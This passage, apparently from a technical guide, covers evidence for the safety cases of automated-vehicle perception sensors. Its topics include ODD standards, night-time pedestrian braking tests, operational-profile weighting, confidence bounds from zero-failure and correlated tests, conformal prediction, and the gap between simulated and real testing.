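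Papers can disagree even about where a collection was recorded. Possatti and colleagues write that the Californian collection was recorded in San Diego, while Pavlitska and colleagues attribute it to San Francisco, Berkeley and Chicago. A safety case that relies on a public collection should therefore take such details from the people who recorded it.

### The standards that supply the headings

Developers can describe the environment using the vocabulary in ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which sets out a hierarchy of operating conditions for automated vehicles and a format for defining an operational design domain (ODD) with it. The standard applies mainly to vehicles that can drive themselves only in certain conditions. ISO still lists the first edition, from August 2023, as the published one.

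The hierarchy has three main branches. Scenery covers the parts of the surroundings that stay in place, such as lanes, road surfaces, junctions and temporary structures. Traffic lights belong here even though their state changes. Environmental conditions cover temperature, wind, rain, snow, particulates in the air, illumination and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. An ODD definition states which conditions it includes, which it excludes and which it allows only under a further condition. Its boundaries need to be objective. For example, a developer could allow rain up to 5 mm per hour but only at speeds below 40 km/h.

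ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions where the vehicle will operate. For a service in Vitória, the target domain includes the city's nights and rainstorms, even if the developers did not design for them. If the target domain extends beyond the ODD, the developers need further safety measures, including a fallback manoeuvre for when the vehicle leaves its ODD. Checks in service need to detect when it has left, and ISO 34503 does not set requirements for this detection.

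The standard also leaves out test procedures. Its headings correspond fairly well to the table's rows from place to speed, but they describe the driving environment more than the measurement. Developers have to add details of the sensor, software and labelling. PAS 1883, a British specification for ODDs first published by BSI in 2020, has a similar structure and the same limits for this purpose.

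IEC TS 62998-1, first published in 2019, comes from machinery safety and covers sensors that protect people, such as a scanner that stops a robot when somebody approaches. It starts with what the sensor can detect and how the surroundings affect that ability, which is closer to the claim in a sensor's safety case. A developer of a warehouse robot might use it for the detection claim and borrow the ISO headings that still make sense indoors, such as illumination and particulates. The safety case should cite the edition of each standard, because a revision can change what a heading includes.

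### What darkness and clothing can do

Developers cannot learn from any standard which conditions will most affect a particular sensor. A test designer could easily overlook clothing, for example, by assuming that bright, reflective clothes can only help.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (2025), Kidd and Spivey tested that assumption for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. They drove three 2023 cars, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road at night. All three cars use cameras to detect pedestrians, and two also have radar. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. Such strips help human drivers recognise a person by how the limbs move.

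The street lighting at the crossing was off, at 10 lux, or at the 20 lux that American federal guidance recommends. The dummy crossed from either side, and the low-beam tests covered 24 combinations of conditions. Kidd and Spivey added two high-beam combinations with the dummy in black. They ran each combination up to three times with each car, stopping earlier when the car's response was already clear. There were 167 runs in total, and the Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2% (one run).

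The table gives the average speed reduction with low beams for the two cars that usually hit the dummy. The figures come from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time.

| Car and street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
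| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips, and the Honda did not slow for the jacket either. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars may have detected the strips as separate pieces rather than as a whole person. The Subaru stopped in time in every run except one, in which the dummy wore the strips under 10 lux of lighting and the car slowed by 82%.

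The effects of clothing and lighting also depend on each other. In the dark, the Mazda slowed more for the reflective jacket than for black clothing, but at 20 lux it slowed more for black. Testers who varied the clothing only in the dark, or the lighting only with the dummy in black, would have missed this. More light did not always help. The Honda slowed by 95% for the white clothing at 10 lux but by only 62% at 20 lux. With so few runs, that difference may be partly chance, but it illustrates the risk of testing only the two ends of a range and assuming that performance between them, or just beyond them, will follow the same pattern.

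IIHS had earlier rated the CR-V "advanced" for avoiding pedestrians at night and the Forester "superior", the top rating. The dummies in the standard test for these ratings wear black shirts and blue trousers, so the ratings are evidence about pedestrians dressed that way. If the description of the environment omits clothing, a reader could easily apply the ratings to somebody in a reflective jacket.

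Kidd and Spivey did no statistical tests because they had only three cars, with very different results. They measured braking, so a car may have detected the dummy and still failed to brake. They put the reflective strips on black cloth, while road workers usually wear them on bright fluorescent clothing, which might preserve the outline of a person.

AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) fills part of that gap. The American motoring organisation tested four cars from 2024 and 2025 with a dummy in ordinary clothes and then in a fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers of the class that road workers wear. The cars approached at 40 km/h, with five runs for each outfit by day and five by night. The night runs were on low beams, without street lighting. When the car gave a warning, the driver released the accelerator but did not brake.

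During the day, all four cars gave a warning in every run, whatever the dummy wore. The results varied much more at night, with five runs each.

| Car | Warned, ordinary clothes | Avoided, ordinary clothes | Warned, high-visibility | Avoided, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
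| All four cars | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Overall, the high-visibility clothes made avoidance slightly more common and warnings slightly less common. Neither total shows that the Accord stopped responding altogether. The fluorescent cloth does seem to have helped the Malibu and perhaps the Tesla.

For a claim about the sensor, warnings are better evidence than collisions. The Tesla warned in all 20 of its day and night runs but still hit the dummy in four, so its failures came after detection. The warning distance also matters. With the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Malibu warned at an average of 18.5 metres by day and 10.8 metres in the four night runs in which it warned at all. The Camry warned at about 22 metres both by day and at night. Evidence that one car's sensor works at night is therefore a poor basis for assuming that another's does.

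These detectors are also far better than older ones. In 2019, AAA ran the same night test on earlier versions of the four models, and none warned or braked in any of 16 runs. AAA ran its newer tests on dry asphalt at one Californian airfield, so they cannot support a claim about rain or fog. Rain puts water on the lens, and fog scatters the headlights back towards the camera. A developer has to test the vehicle in each condition or exclude it from the ODD.

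### Weighting the rates by how the vehicle will be used

An overall detection rate depends on how often each condition occurs in the test, and testers usually choose that for their own convenience. Suppose a sensor detects 98% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night. The overall rate is the sum over all conditions:

overall rate = sum of (share of demands in the condition) × (detection rate in the condition)

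If a sensor detects 98% of pedestrians by day and 80% at night, and 5% of the test demands are at night, its overall detection rate is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 80% = 97.1%. In a service where 40% of the demands are at night, the same sensor's overall rate is 0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 80% = 90.8%. Its day and night rates have not changed, but it now misses 92 pedestrians in every thousand instead of 29, and 80 of the 92 are at night.

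The shares in service make up the operational profile. Reweighting means measuring the rate in each condition and then averaging the rates, weighted by the profile's shares instead of the test's. Developers can estimate the shares from timetables, traffic counts, weather records and the logs of similar vehicles, but they have to count demands rather than hours or kilometres. A shuttle might spend 40% of its hours in the dark but meet only 15% of its pedestrians then, because the streets empty in the evening. Using the 15% share, its overall rate would be 95.3%.

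A reweighted rate is only as reliable as the measurement in the rarer condition. A test of 1,000 demands with 5% at night has just 50 night demands, ten of which are misses in this example. If those 50 receive 40% of the weight, one more miss at night lowers the overall rate by 0.8 points, compared with 0.06 points for one more miss by day. Developers who know the profile before testing can avoid this problem by running far more of the tests at night.

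A description of the environment also can't supply a success rate for conditions that nobody tested. Suppose a tenth of the demands in service occur in rain, but the test included no rain. If the sensor succeeds on 90.8% of demands in the dry, its overall success rate could be anywhere from 81.7%, if it always fails in rain, to 91.7%, if it never does. The developers then have to test in rain, exclude rain from the ODD or accept the lower figure.

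Reporting error rates separately for each condition may not be enough, because performance at night in the rain can be worse than the rate for either condition would suggest. But ten conditions with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, too many to test properly. Developers have to choose the combinations that they have a physical reason to expect trouble from, such as night and rain, when wet roads reflect headlights, and those whose conditions interact in their test results.

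Even in a correctly weighted average, good performance in one condition can offset bad performance in another. For example, if 20% of a service's demands occur at night and the requirement is 95% overall, the developers could meet it by raising the daytime rate to 98.75% and leaving the night rate at 80%. This would not improve performance for people crossing the road at night.

IIHS reports that automatic braking for pedestrians reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes a negligible difference on dark roads. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness, according to Kidd and Spivey. An average over all crashes therefore overstates how well the braking works in the conditions where most of these deaths occur.

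A safety case should therefore set a minimum rate for each important condition as well as an overall rate. The pedestrian claim might require at least 99% by day and 97% at night on lit streets, and bar the vehicle from unlit ones. Each minimum would have to hold separately for pedestrians in dark, white and reflective clothing. The 2024 Accord's night results would fail this requirement, but a system with a similar weakness might pass a requirement on the combined rate for all clothing if road workers were rare enough in the test.

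## Calculating how much confidence the tests give

A minimum detection rate of 97% at night applies to every approach the vehicle will make in the dark, but testers see only a sample of those approaches, so a weak sensor can pass a short test by luck. Testers can calculate the probability of this and report it beside the rate if they have a list of independent demands with one outcome for each.

### When the sensor misses nothing

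Suppose a sensor detects a share r of traffic lights, and testers pick n approaches at random from those the vehicle will make. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that the sensor succeeds on all n is r^n. For a sensor that detects exactly 95% of lights, the probability of 18 successes in a row is 0.95^18, or 40%, and for any worse sensor it is lower. Testers who accept "at least 95%" after 18 successes therefore run at most a 40% risk of accepting a sensor that falls short. The remaining 60% is their confidence:

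confidence = 1 − r^n

The table gives the smallest number of approaches, all successful, that supports each claim.

| Claimed detection rate | 60% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 18 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 92 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 916 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

At 95% confidence, the number of approaches needed is close to 3 divided by the claimed miss rate. Claiming a miss rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many approaches, while raising confidence from 60% to 95% takes slightly more than three times as many.

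Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence in a bound typically means that software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The probability that this particular sensor meets the bound is different, because it also depends on what was known before the test. If every success rate from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely beforehand, 17 successes would be enough for a 60% probability that the rate is at least 95%.

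One test result supports many pairs of rate and confidence. Eighteen successes in 18 approaches give 60% confidence that the success rate is at least 95%, and 95% confidence that it is at least 85%. A reader who sees only the 95% rate could easily overestimate the strength of the evidence. A sensor that detects 90% of lights would still produce 18 straight successes 15% of the time.

### When the sensor misses some

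With k misses in n approaches, testers ask how likely a barely adequate sensor would be to do that well or better. They add up the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k misses, and look for the rate r at which the total equals one minus the confidence:

sum over i from 0 to k of C(n, i) × (1 − r)^i × r^(n−i) = 1 − confidence

The Clopper-Pearson lower bound, published in 1934, solves this problem. It reduces to the simpler rule when k is zero. The table gives the number of approaches needed for 95% confidence.

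| Misses in the test | To claim 95% | To claim 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. Suppose they plan 59 approaches, see one miss, and carry on to 93 without another. Under this procedure, a sensor with a rate of exactly 95% has a 4.8% chance of getting through the first 59 without a miss, and a further 2.6% chance of passing after the extension to 93. Its total chance of passing is about 7.5%, so the testers have 92.5% confidence and can't report 95%.

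The shortest test is also a poor choice for a good sensor, because one that detects 99% of lights has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 59 approaches and failing. If the testers plan 181 approaches and allow four misses, the same sensor passes 96% of the time, and a sensor that detects fewer than 95% of lights still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

These numbers apply to each minimum rate separately. The pedestrian requirement sets six rates: 99% by day and 97% at night for each of dark, white and reflective clothing. Meeting it at 95% confidence takes 299 approaches for each type of clothing by day and 99 at night, or 1,194 in all, with no misses. The testers don't need to correct for having six rates, because a sensor that is too weak on any one of them has at most a 5% chance of passing that part of the test.

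### Where the Vitória figures may come from

Bloomfield and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at the 60% confidence in the Vitória claim. The figure is unlikely to be a score threshold, since Possatti and colleagues used thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. It is close to the detector's precision (61%) and recall (62%) on the Vitória images, but neither is a measure of confidence.

Eighteen approaches without a miss would give 60% confidence in the claimed rate of 95%. The five approaches in the four shorter test runs were all successful, but by themselves they give 23% confidence in that rate. At 95% confidence, they support a rate of only 55%.

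To reach 18 approaches, the run along the whole avenue would have to add 13 without a miss. The run could include that many. The camera takes 16 images a second, so the run's roughly 2,950 images with a relevant light within 100 metres cover about 184 seconds. At 35 km/h the car covers 100 metres in about 10.3 seconds, so 13 approaches would take about 134 seconds and leave 50 for waiting at red lights. But this run passes the same forks as the shorter ones, and a branch that hides a signal in one run probably hides it in the others. The 18 approaches would therefore be weaker evidence than approaches to 18 different junctions.

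Bloomfield and colleagues may instead have calculated the claim from individual images. At the lower threshold, the system correctly read 6,713 of about 7,060 images that showed a relevant red or green light, or 95.1%. If the images were independent, this result would give between 60% and 70% confidence that the true rate is above 95%. This matches both published figures fairly well, although it may be a coincidence. If Bloomfield and colleagues did calculate the claim this way, the 60% depends on the assumption that the images are independent, which is certainly false.

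### Why images give too much confidence

The results for red lights show how large the error can be. Possatti and colleagues compared the system's readings with the labels for about 4,100 images of red lights. The system read 3,937 (96%) correctly and 13 as green. For nearly all the others, it reported that it could not read the light. If the images were independent, this result would give more than 99% confidence that the system reads at least 95% of red lights correctly.

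But the images come from only a few approaches, perhaps as few as six. In one short run, the system processed 1,336 images of red lights in about 84 seconds. The car was travelling at about 31 km/h before it slowed. At that speed it would cover 100 metres in 12 seconds, so it must have spent most of the 84 seconds crawling or standing still. If the light had stayed red for another minute, the system would probably have added 960 correct readings of a signal it had already recognised, and the calculated confidence would have risen just because the light changed later.

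The errors also come in groups. Twelve of the 13 green readings are from the run along the whole avenue, where Possatti and colleagues saw them for brief moments on one approach, far from the light. Those twelve images cover three-quarters of a second. The system showed green on red in 0.3% of images, but on at least one of a small number of approaches. Whether that approach counts as a failure depends on the car's distance from the light and whether the reading could have affected its braking. Testers need to settle this rule before they look at the results.

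The safest remedy is to count approaches instead of images. But if low sun causes the misses, ten approaches in the same half hour share that cause and are closer to one observation than ten. The testers should therefore count at the level where the likely causes of a miss change, which may be the junction, the day or the test run.

Testers who want to keep the individual images can widen the interval instead. Survey statisticians use the design effect:

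design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of images per approach and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two images from the same approach. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the number of independent images that would be equally informative. Suppose the 4,100 images come from six approaches, about 684 each, and the correlation is 0.1. The design effect is then about 69, so the 4,100 images are as informative as about 59 independent ones. Even with this weak correlation, two misses in 59 independent images would give 57% confidence in a rate of 95%, and three misses would give 34%, instead of the earlier 99%.

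The correction also works for approaches grouped into test runs. With ten approaches per run and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so testers would need about 165 approaches instead of 59. Testers can't estimate the correlation from a test without misses, because every outcome is the same. They have to estimate it from earlier tests in which the sensor failed, or assume a pessimistic value.

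### What the score threshold changes

The count of successes also depends on the score threshold. In the five short approaches, the first correct reading came as close as 84 metres to the light at a threshold of 0.2, and as close as 59 metres at 0.5. If the car takes half a second to react and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, its stopping distance in metres is 0.5v + v²/6, where v is its speed in metres per second.

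| Speed | Gentle stopping distance | In time at threshold 0.2 | In time at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 26 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 50 km/h | 39 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 60 km/h | 55 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 70 km/h | 73 m | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The car approached the lights at about 30 to 40 km/h, and at those speeds the threshold makes no difference to this count. On a 70 km/h road, the choice of threshold would decide between five successes in five, which support a detection rate of at least 55% at 95% confidence, and three in five, which support only 19%. Both figures hold only if the system would detect the lights equally early at the higher speed, which nobody tested.

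Counting the first correct reading as a success is also lenient. Possatti and colleagues found that the readings at 0.5 were "fickle", because the detector kept losing distant lights. The car needs a reading that stays correct, so a stricter test would require the right colour in every image from the braking point onwards, or in enough of them for the planner to act on.

Developers can't try both thresholds on the same approaches and then report the better one at 95% confidence. An inadequate sensor has up to a 5% chance of passing at each threshold, so its chance of passing at one or the other can reach 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the developers can test each threshold at 97.5% confidence, which takes 72 successes instead of 59. They can also choose the threshold on one set of approaches and test it on another.

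### When one miss makes the next more likely

Approaches can depend on each other even if testers count each one only once. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, Salako and Zhao describe this with a model that the statistician Jerome Klotz published in 1973. The model has two parameters, the overall miss rate x and the probability λ that another miss follows a miss. The probability of n successes in a row is

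(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n−1)

If λ equals x, a miss has no effect on the next demand and the formula becomes (1 − x)^n, the zero-failure rule. If λ is larger than x, misses and successes both cluster. The table applies the model to a claimed detection rate of 95%.

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Confidence from 59 successes | Successes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 95% | 59 |
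| 50% | 80% | 112 |
| 80% | 49% | 280 |
| 100% | 5% | No number is enough |

In the last row, the first outcome determines all the others. A sensor with a 5% miss rate then has a 95% chance of passing a test of any length, so a longer test gives no more confidence.

Testers rarely know λ, so Salako and Zhao let an assessor be unsure whether the tests are independent, and calculate the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. They call this approach conservative Bayesian inference. In one of their cases, the target is at most one failure in 10,000 demands, which is the target for a backup protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The assessors are 90% sure that the tests are independent and give a 5% chance to positive correlation. As successes accumulate, their worst-case confidence at first stays close to the result calculated for independent tests, then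 rises more slowly, reaches a peak and falls towards zero.

A long run of successes can reduce confidence in a sensor, as a small invented example shows. Before testing, an assessor gives a 90% probability to a good sensor with a 1% miss rate and independent misses. The other 10% goes to a bad sensor with a 10% miss rate, split equally between one with independent misses and one whose first outcome repeats for the whole test, perhaps because every approach takes place in the same easy conditions. After about 20 successes, the probability of the good sensor has risen to 93.5%, because the test has nearly ruled out independent misses at a rate of 10%. After 300 successes, it has dropped to 50%, because the good sensor would get through 300 approaches without a miss only 5% of the time, while the bad sensor with the repeating outcome would do so 90% of the time.

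If the sensor instead had 299 successes and one miss, the assessor could rule out that it always repeats its first outcome and be almost certain that it is the good sensor. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find the same effect in a more realistic model. In some of their cases, a system that failed occasionally earns more confidence than one that never failed. They treat each mile driven by an autonomous vehicle as one trial and each fatal event as a failure. With no failures, an assessor who doubts that the trials are independent eventually loses confidence, but with a few failures among enough successful miles, confidence can approach certainty. It takes much more driving to make up for failures on successive miles than for isolated ones.

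The effect disappears if the software might have no faults. Salako and Zhao allow for this possibility in a simple nuclear protection system, where the worst-case confidence levels off instead of falling. They do not allow for it in autonomous vehicles, whose software relies on imperfect machine learning.

After a long run of tests without a miss, developers should check whether the approaches were too easy and whether the people or software scoring the test overlooked failures. They can also reduce the dependence between results by spreading the approaches over different days, junctions and weather.

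*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reaches similar conclusions for learned classifiers. Salako and Muhammad count each decision by a classifier, rather than each camera or LiDAR sample, as one trial. They accept that successive decisions may still depend on each other and that driving data cluster by route and weather. In their example, if the assessor has any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence in a failure rate below 1% again rises and then falls, and it falls sooner when the doubt is greater.

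The main result is that when a record counts failures without separating misses from false alarms, a calculation that looks cautious can be too optimistic. In one case, a safety monitor makes about 900 billion decisions without a failure and then fails once. If the record gives the type of failure, restoring 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion further successes. If the type is missing, the calculation gives roughly a thousandth of that number. Under weaker assumptions about the monitor's possible failure rates, no number of further successes is enough once the type is known. These numbers are far beyond any road test, but the practical advice, that testers should record the type of every error, is easy to follow.

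An operator may also want to know how likely the sensor is to handle the next 20 approaches without a miss. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for the lowest such probability. Suppose earlier evidence makes an assessor 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 1%, and the assessor has no opinion about how high it is otherwise. The lowest probability of 20 straight successes is then 74% before any tests and 81% after 59 successes. Further testing can't raise it much, because a sensor with a miss rate of exactly 1% completes 20 approaches without a miss only 82% of the time. The formula assumes independent demands, and Salako and Muhammad warn that small departures from independence can have a large effect.

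### What conformal prediction guarantees

The calculations so far assess a sensor without changing its output. Conformal prediction uses test data to adjust the output until it meets a chosen error rate. It treats the network as a black box, so it works with almost any detector.

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, apply this method to images taken from a train driver's viewpoint. They enlarge the detector's boxes to reach a preset probability of enclosing the signals. In its simplest form, the method needs a calibration set of labelled signals that were not used in training. If there are 99 of these, the developers measure how many pixels each predicted box would have to grow to enclose the real signal. They sort the 99 margins and add the 95th smallest to every future box. If the next signal is of the same kind as the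 99, its margin is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The enlarged box encloses the signal if that margin is among the lowest 95, so the chance of success is at least 95%.

A wider margin does nothing for a signal that the detector missed. In a follow-up, *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023) add a method based on conformal risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss. The loss could be the share of signals missed in an image. Developers can use the technique to set the score threshold. They start with a strict threshold and relax it until

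(total loss on the n calibration items + largest possible loss) / (n + 1) ≤ target

With 99 approaches, a loss of 1 for each miss and a target of 5%, the procedure stops at the first threshold with no more than four misses. With only 19 approaches, it stops only at a threshold with no misses.

These numbers are much smaller than the 59 successes in the earlier table because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. If many teams each calibrated a sensor on their own 99 approaches, the sensors would miss at most 5% of lights on average, but as many as 44% of the teams could end up with a sensor that misses more. By the binomial calculation, four misses in 99 approaches give only about 55% confidence in a rate of 95%. A team that wants 95% confidence in its own sensor can allow at most one miss in 99. A safety case should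 therefore not present a "95% conformal guarantee" as 95% confidence.

Setting the score threshold and the box margin from the same data is also difficult, because the threshold determines which boxes need a margin. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extend the method to handle this. They set the threshold first, then the margin and the set of possible labels, using only one calibration set. Their guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size and does not require a model of how the images arise.

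The method requires that its most permissive setting reduce the loss to zero. A detector that draws no box around some signals at any threshold doesn't meet this condition on its own, so the developers would need a fallback, such as stopping the train when the detector doesn't find a signal shown on the map. The guarantee also covers only the loss the developers choose, so a limit on misses does not limit false alarms.

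The most important assumption is about the environment. Conformal methods generally require the calibration items and the next item to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. In the 2025 paper, Andéol and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the items are drawn independently from the same conditions, which implies exchangeability. The calibration images have to come from the conditions in which the sensor will work, although the training images may come from elsewhere.

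Successive images from one approach aren't exchangeable with an image from a different junction, because they resemble one another more than they resemble that image. A thousand images from ten approaches therefore don't provide a calibration set of a thousand. Images from dry afternoons aren't exchangeable with images from a wet night either, and collecting more on dry afternoons would not help. The same problem arises when the operator changes the camera or when the view of the signals changes with the seasons, for example as leaves grow in front of them.

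Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee is an average over all conditions, so it can hide poor performance at night, just as an overall detection rate can. Developers can calibrate each condition separately, but they then need a separate set of signal approaches for each one. For a train, they might choose calibration runs at random from a full year's timetable, take one item from each passage of a signal, and set separate thresholds for day and night. If the train will later run on other lines, they also have to sample the lines at random, because many passages of the same few signals give little evidence of how the sensor will perform on new ones.

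## Adding evidence from simulation, public datasets and development

The rule requiring 299 approaches without a miss to claim a 99% detection rate assumes that the road test is the only evidence. Developers have usually also run the network on public images and in a simulator, and kept records of how they trained it. They would like to use this evidence to justify fewer road tests. How many fewer depends on what each kind of evidence shows about the sensor's performance on the road.

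### Four layers of evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues sort the evidence into four layers by the environment it comes from. The layers apply to both the sensor and the whole vehicle.

| Environment | Typical evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Outcomes of approaches on the intended roads | A detection rate with a stated confidence | Conditions that the test did not include |
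| Simulated | Outcomes in a modelled world | A list of conditions that cause misses | Whether the sensor does the same on the road |
| Development | Records of data collection, labelling, training and tools | A belief, before the test, that the sensor meets its target | The rate itself |
| Generic | Scores on public datasets | Sound software that runs fast enough | The rate in any particular place |

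For the generic layer, their example is a version of YOLO trained on the COCO photographs that processes at least 20 images a second with a mean average precision of at least 0.5. This is good evidence that the software works and responds in time. Speed hardly depends on the training images, so the speed figure also applies to a new task if the testers measured it on the kind of computer the vehicle will use. At that speed, the detector processes an image about every 0.7 metres in a car travelling at 50 km/h. The result also suggests that developers could retrain the detector if the requirements change.

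The precision score carries over much less well. Even a score on public images of traffic lights supports a detection rate only if those lights are representative of the ones on the vehicle's route. For example, the detector that found 91% of the labelled lights in Germany found 62% in Vitória.

Scores on public datasets can also rise for reasons that don't help a developer working elsewhere. In a study that Bloomfield and colleagues review, researchers trained YOLO on several mixtures of images and tested it on the Californian traffic-light collection. Adding another sequence from the same collection clearly improved the result, while adding images from Paris had a smaller and less certain effect. The best version still missed about one labelled light in nine at every threshold. A developer in another city would probably need to collect images there to get a similar improvement.

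Development evidence covers the choice of algorithm, the tools, the data and the training process. A reviewer might find that the developers trained the network for so long that it memorised its examples, or that they never checked the labels. If the reviewer finds no such faults, good performance is more plausible, but the review doesn't produce a miss rate. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using this evidence to form an initial belief about the sensor, then updating that belief with trial results. They call the justification for combining the two "extremely important and technically challenging", partly because each kind of evidence measures something different.

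### Simulators, rigs, tracks and roads

Developers can run trials in four settings, which differ in how much the testers control and how much of the world is real.

| Trial | Control | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulation | Nearly complete, including staged crashes | Artificial images, a modelled sensor and an ordinary computer | High |
| Hardware in the loop | Nearly complete | Artificial input, but the vehicle's own computer | High |
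| Test track | Partial | Real sensor, road and light, but staged events | Moderate |
| Open road | Very little | Real throughout | Low |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing can expose faults that a full simulation misses. Developers often shrink a network to fit the vehicle's computer, by storing its weights with fewer digits or removing some of them, and the smaller network may miss objects that the original found. A safety case therefore needs results from the network that the vehicle will run. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practice at several companies, reports that developers repeat their simulated tests after shrinking a network.

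The practitioners in that study also judged a simulator by its purpose. A crude human figure that moves at the right speed may be enough to test whether the planning software brakes, but it is little help in testing whether a camera would detect a person in a dark coat. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns that some simulators produce different outcomes from the same scenario. Testers should therefore run a few scenarios several times before they rely on one run per scenario.

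Track tests use real sensors and real objects, but the weather may be artificial. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements from an outdoor rain facility where settings of 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour produced average rates of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm per hour. A tester who copied the highest setting into the safety case would have claimed 60% more rain than fell. Xia and colleagues also measured rain at 45 points in a space of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and found that it was uneven under one setting, so they recommend describing the rain along the sensor's line of sight.

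Artificial rain can even reverse a trend. In one experiment they review, a LiDAR received fewer returns from a target as the rain grew heavier, but the number partly recovered at 120 mm per hour. The experimenters attributed this to the nozzles, which produced different drops at different settings. Anyone who looked only at the rain rate might have concluded that the heaviest rain was less of a problem than moderate rain.

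### Checking whether simulated results predict real ones

Testers can check a simulator directly, by comparing its rain, light or images with real ones, or indirectly, by comparing what the sensor does in simulation and in reality. A detection claim needs the indirect check because, as *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) explains, a detector may respond differently to two images that look alike according to image-quality measures.

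The most informative check uses matched pairs. Testers record real approaches, rebuild each one in the simulator with the same positions, speeds and light, and run the same detector at the same threshold on both. These results are invented:

| | Found on the road | Missed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Found in simulation | 182 | 8 |
| Missed in simulation | 8 | 2 |

The detection rate is 95% in both simulation and the real tests, but the simulator reproduced only two of the ten real misses. It evidently doesn't capture what causes them, so there is little reason to expect the two rates to stay close when the weather or the route changes.

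*Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a simulated LiDAR. A simple model that dropped detections at random matched the real detector's overall precision but dropped them in the wrong places. Vehicle paths reconstructed from its output had significantly different errors from paths reconstructed from real detections. With a model that imitated the spatial pattern of the misses, the errors did not differ significantly.

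In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used matched tests to find where the gap comes from. They drove a small indoor car with a camera and a depth sensor around real obstacles in two rooms, and rebuilt both rooms in a simulator. They compared the real runs with full simulation and two mixtures of real and simulated testing. In one, the real car drove while its software received only simulated images. In the other, called mixed reality, the computer drew selected objects into the real camera's pictures. Over hundreds of tests, errors in what the car saw changed its driving more than errors in how it moved. Only mixed reality reproduced the failures of the real runs.

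For a road vehicle, this suggests keeping the real street in the image and simulating only what would be dangerous to stage, such as a child running into the road. The size of the gap for a small car indoors is weak evidence of its size for a full-size car in the rain, although the main cause may well be the same.

*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) measured the problem for roadside LiDAR at junctions in Hannover and Los Angeles. The researchers trained detectors only on simulated copies of the junctions and tested them on real recordings. The copies contained no walking pedestrians, and their objects were smaller and sparser than real ones. A simulated frame had about 220,000 points, while the real test frames had 50,000. Correcting such differences improved the detectors on the real frames used for checking, but typically only a quarter to three quarters of that gain carried over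 to the real test frames. In the last round for Hannover, where the frames used for checking came from the same recording sessions as the test frames, about 85% carried over.

These detectors were trained in simulation. A safety case more often uses simulation to test a detector trained on real images, but the same warning applies. If testers adjust a simulator until it agrees with some real recordings, that agreement overstates how well it will predict others. Testers should set some real sessions aside, use the simulator to predict the detector's misses in them, and decide beforehand how large an error they will accept.

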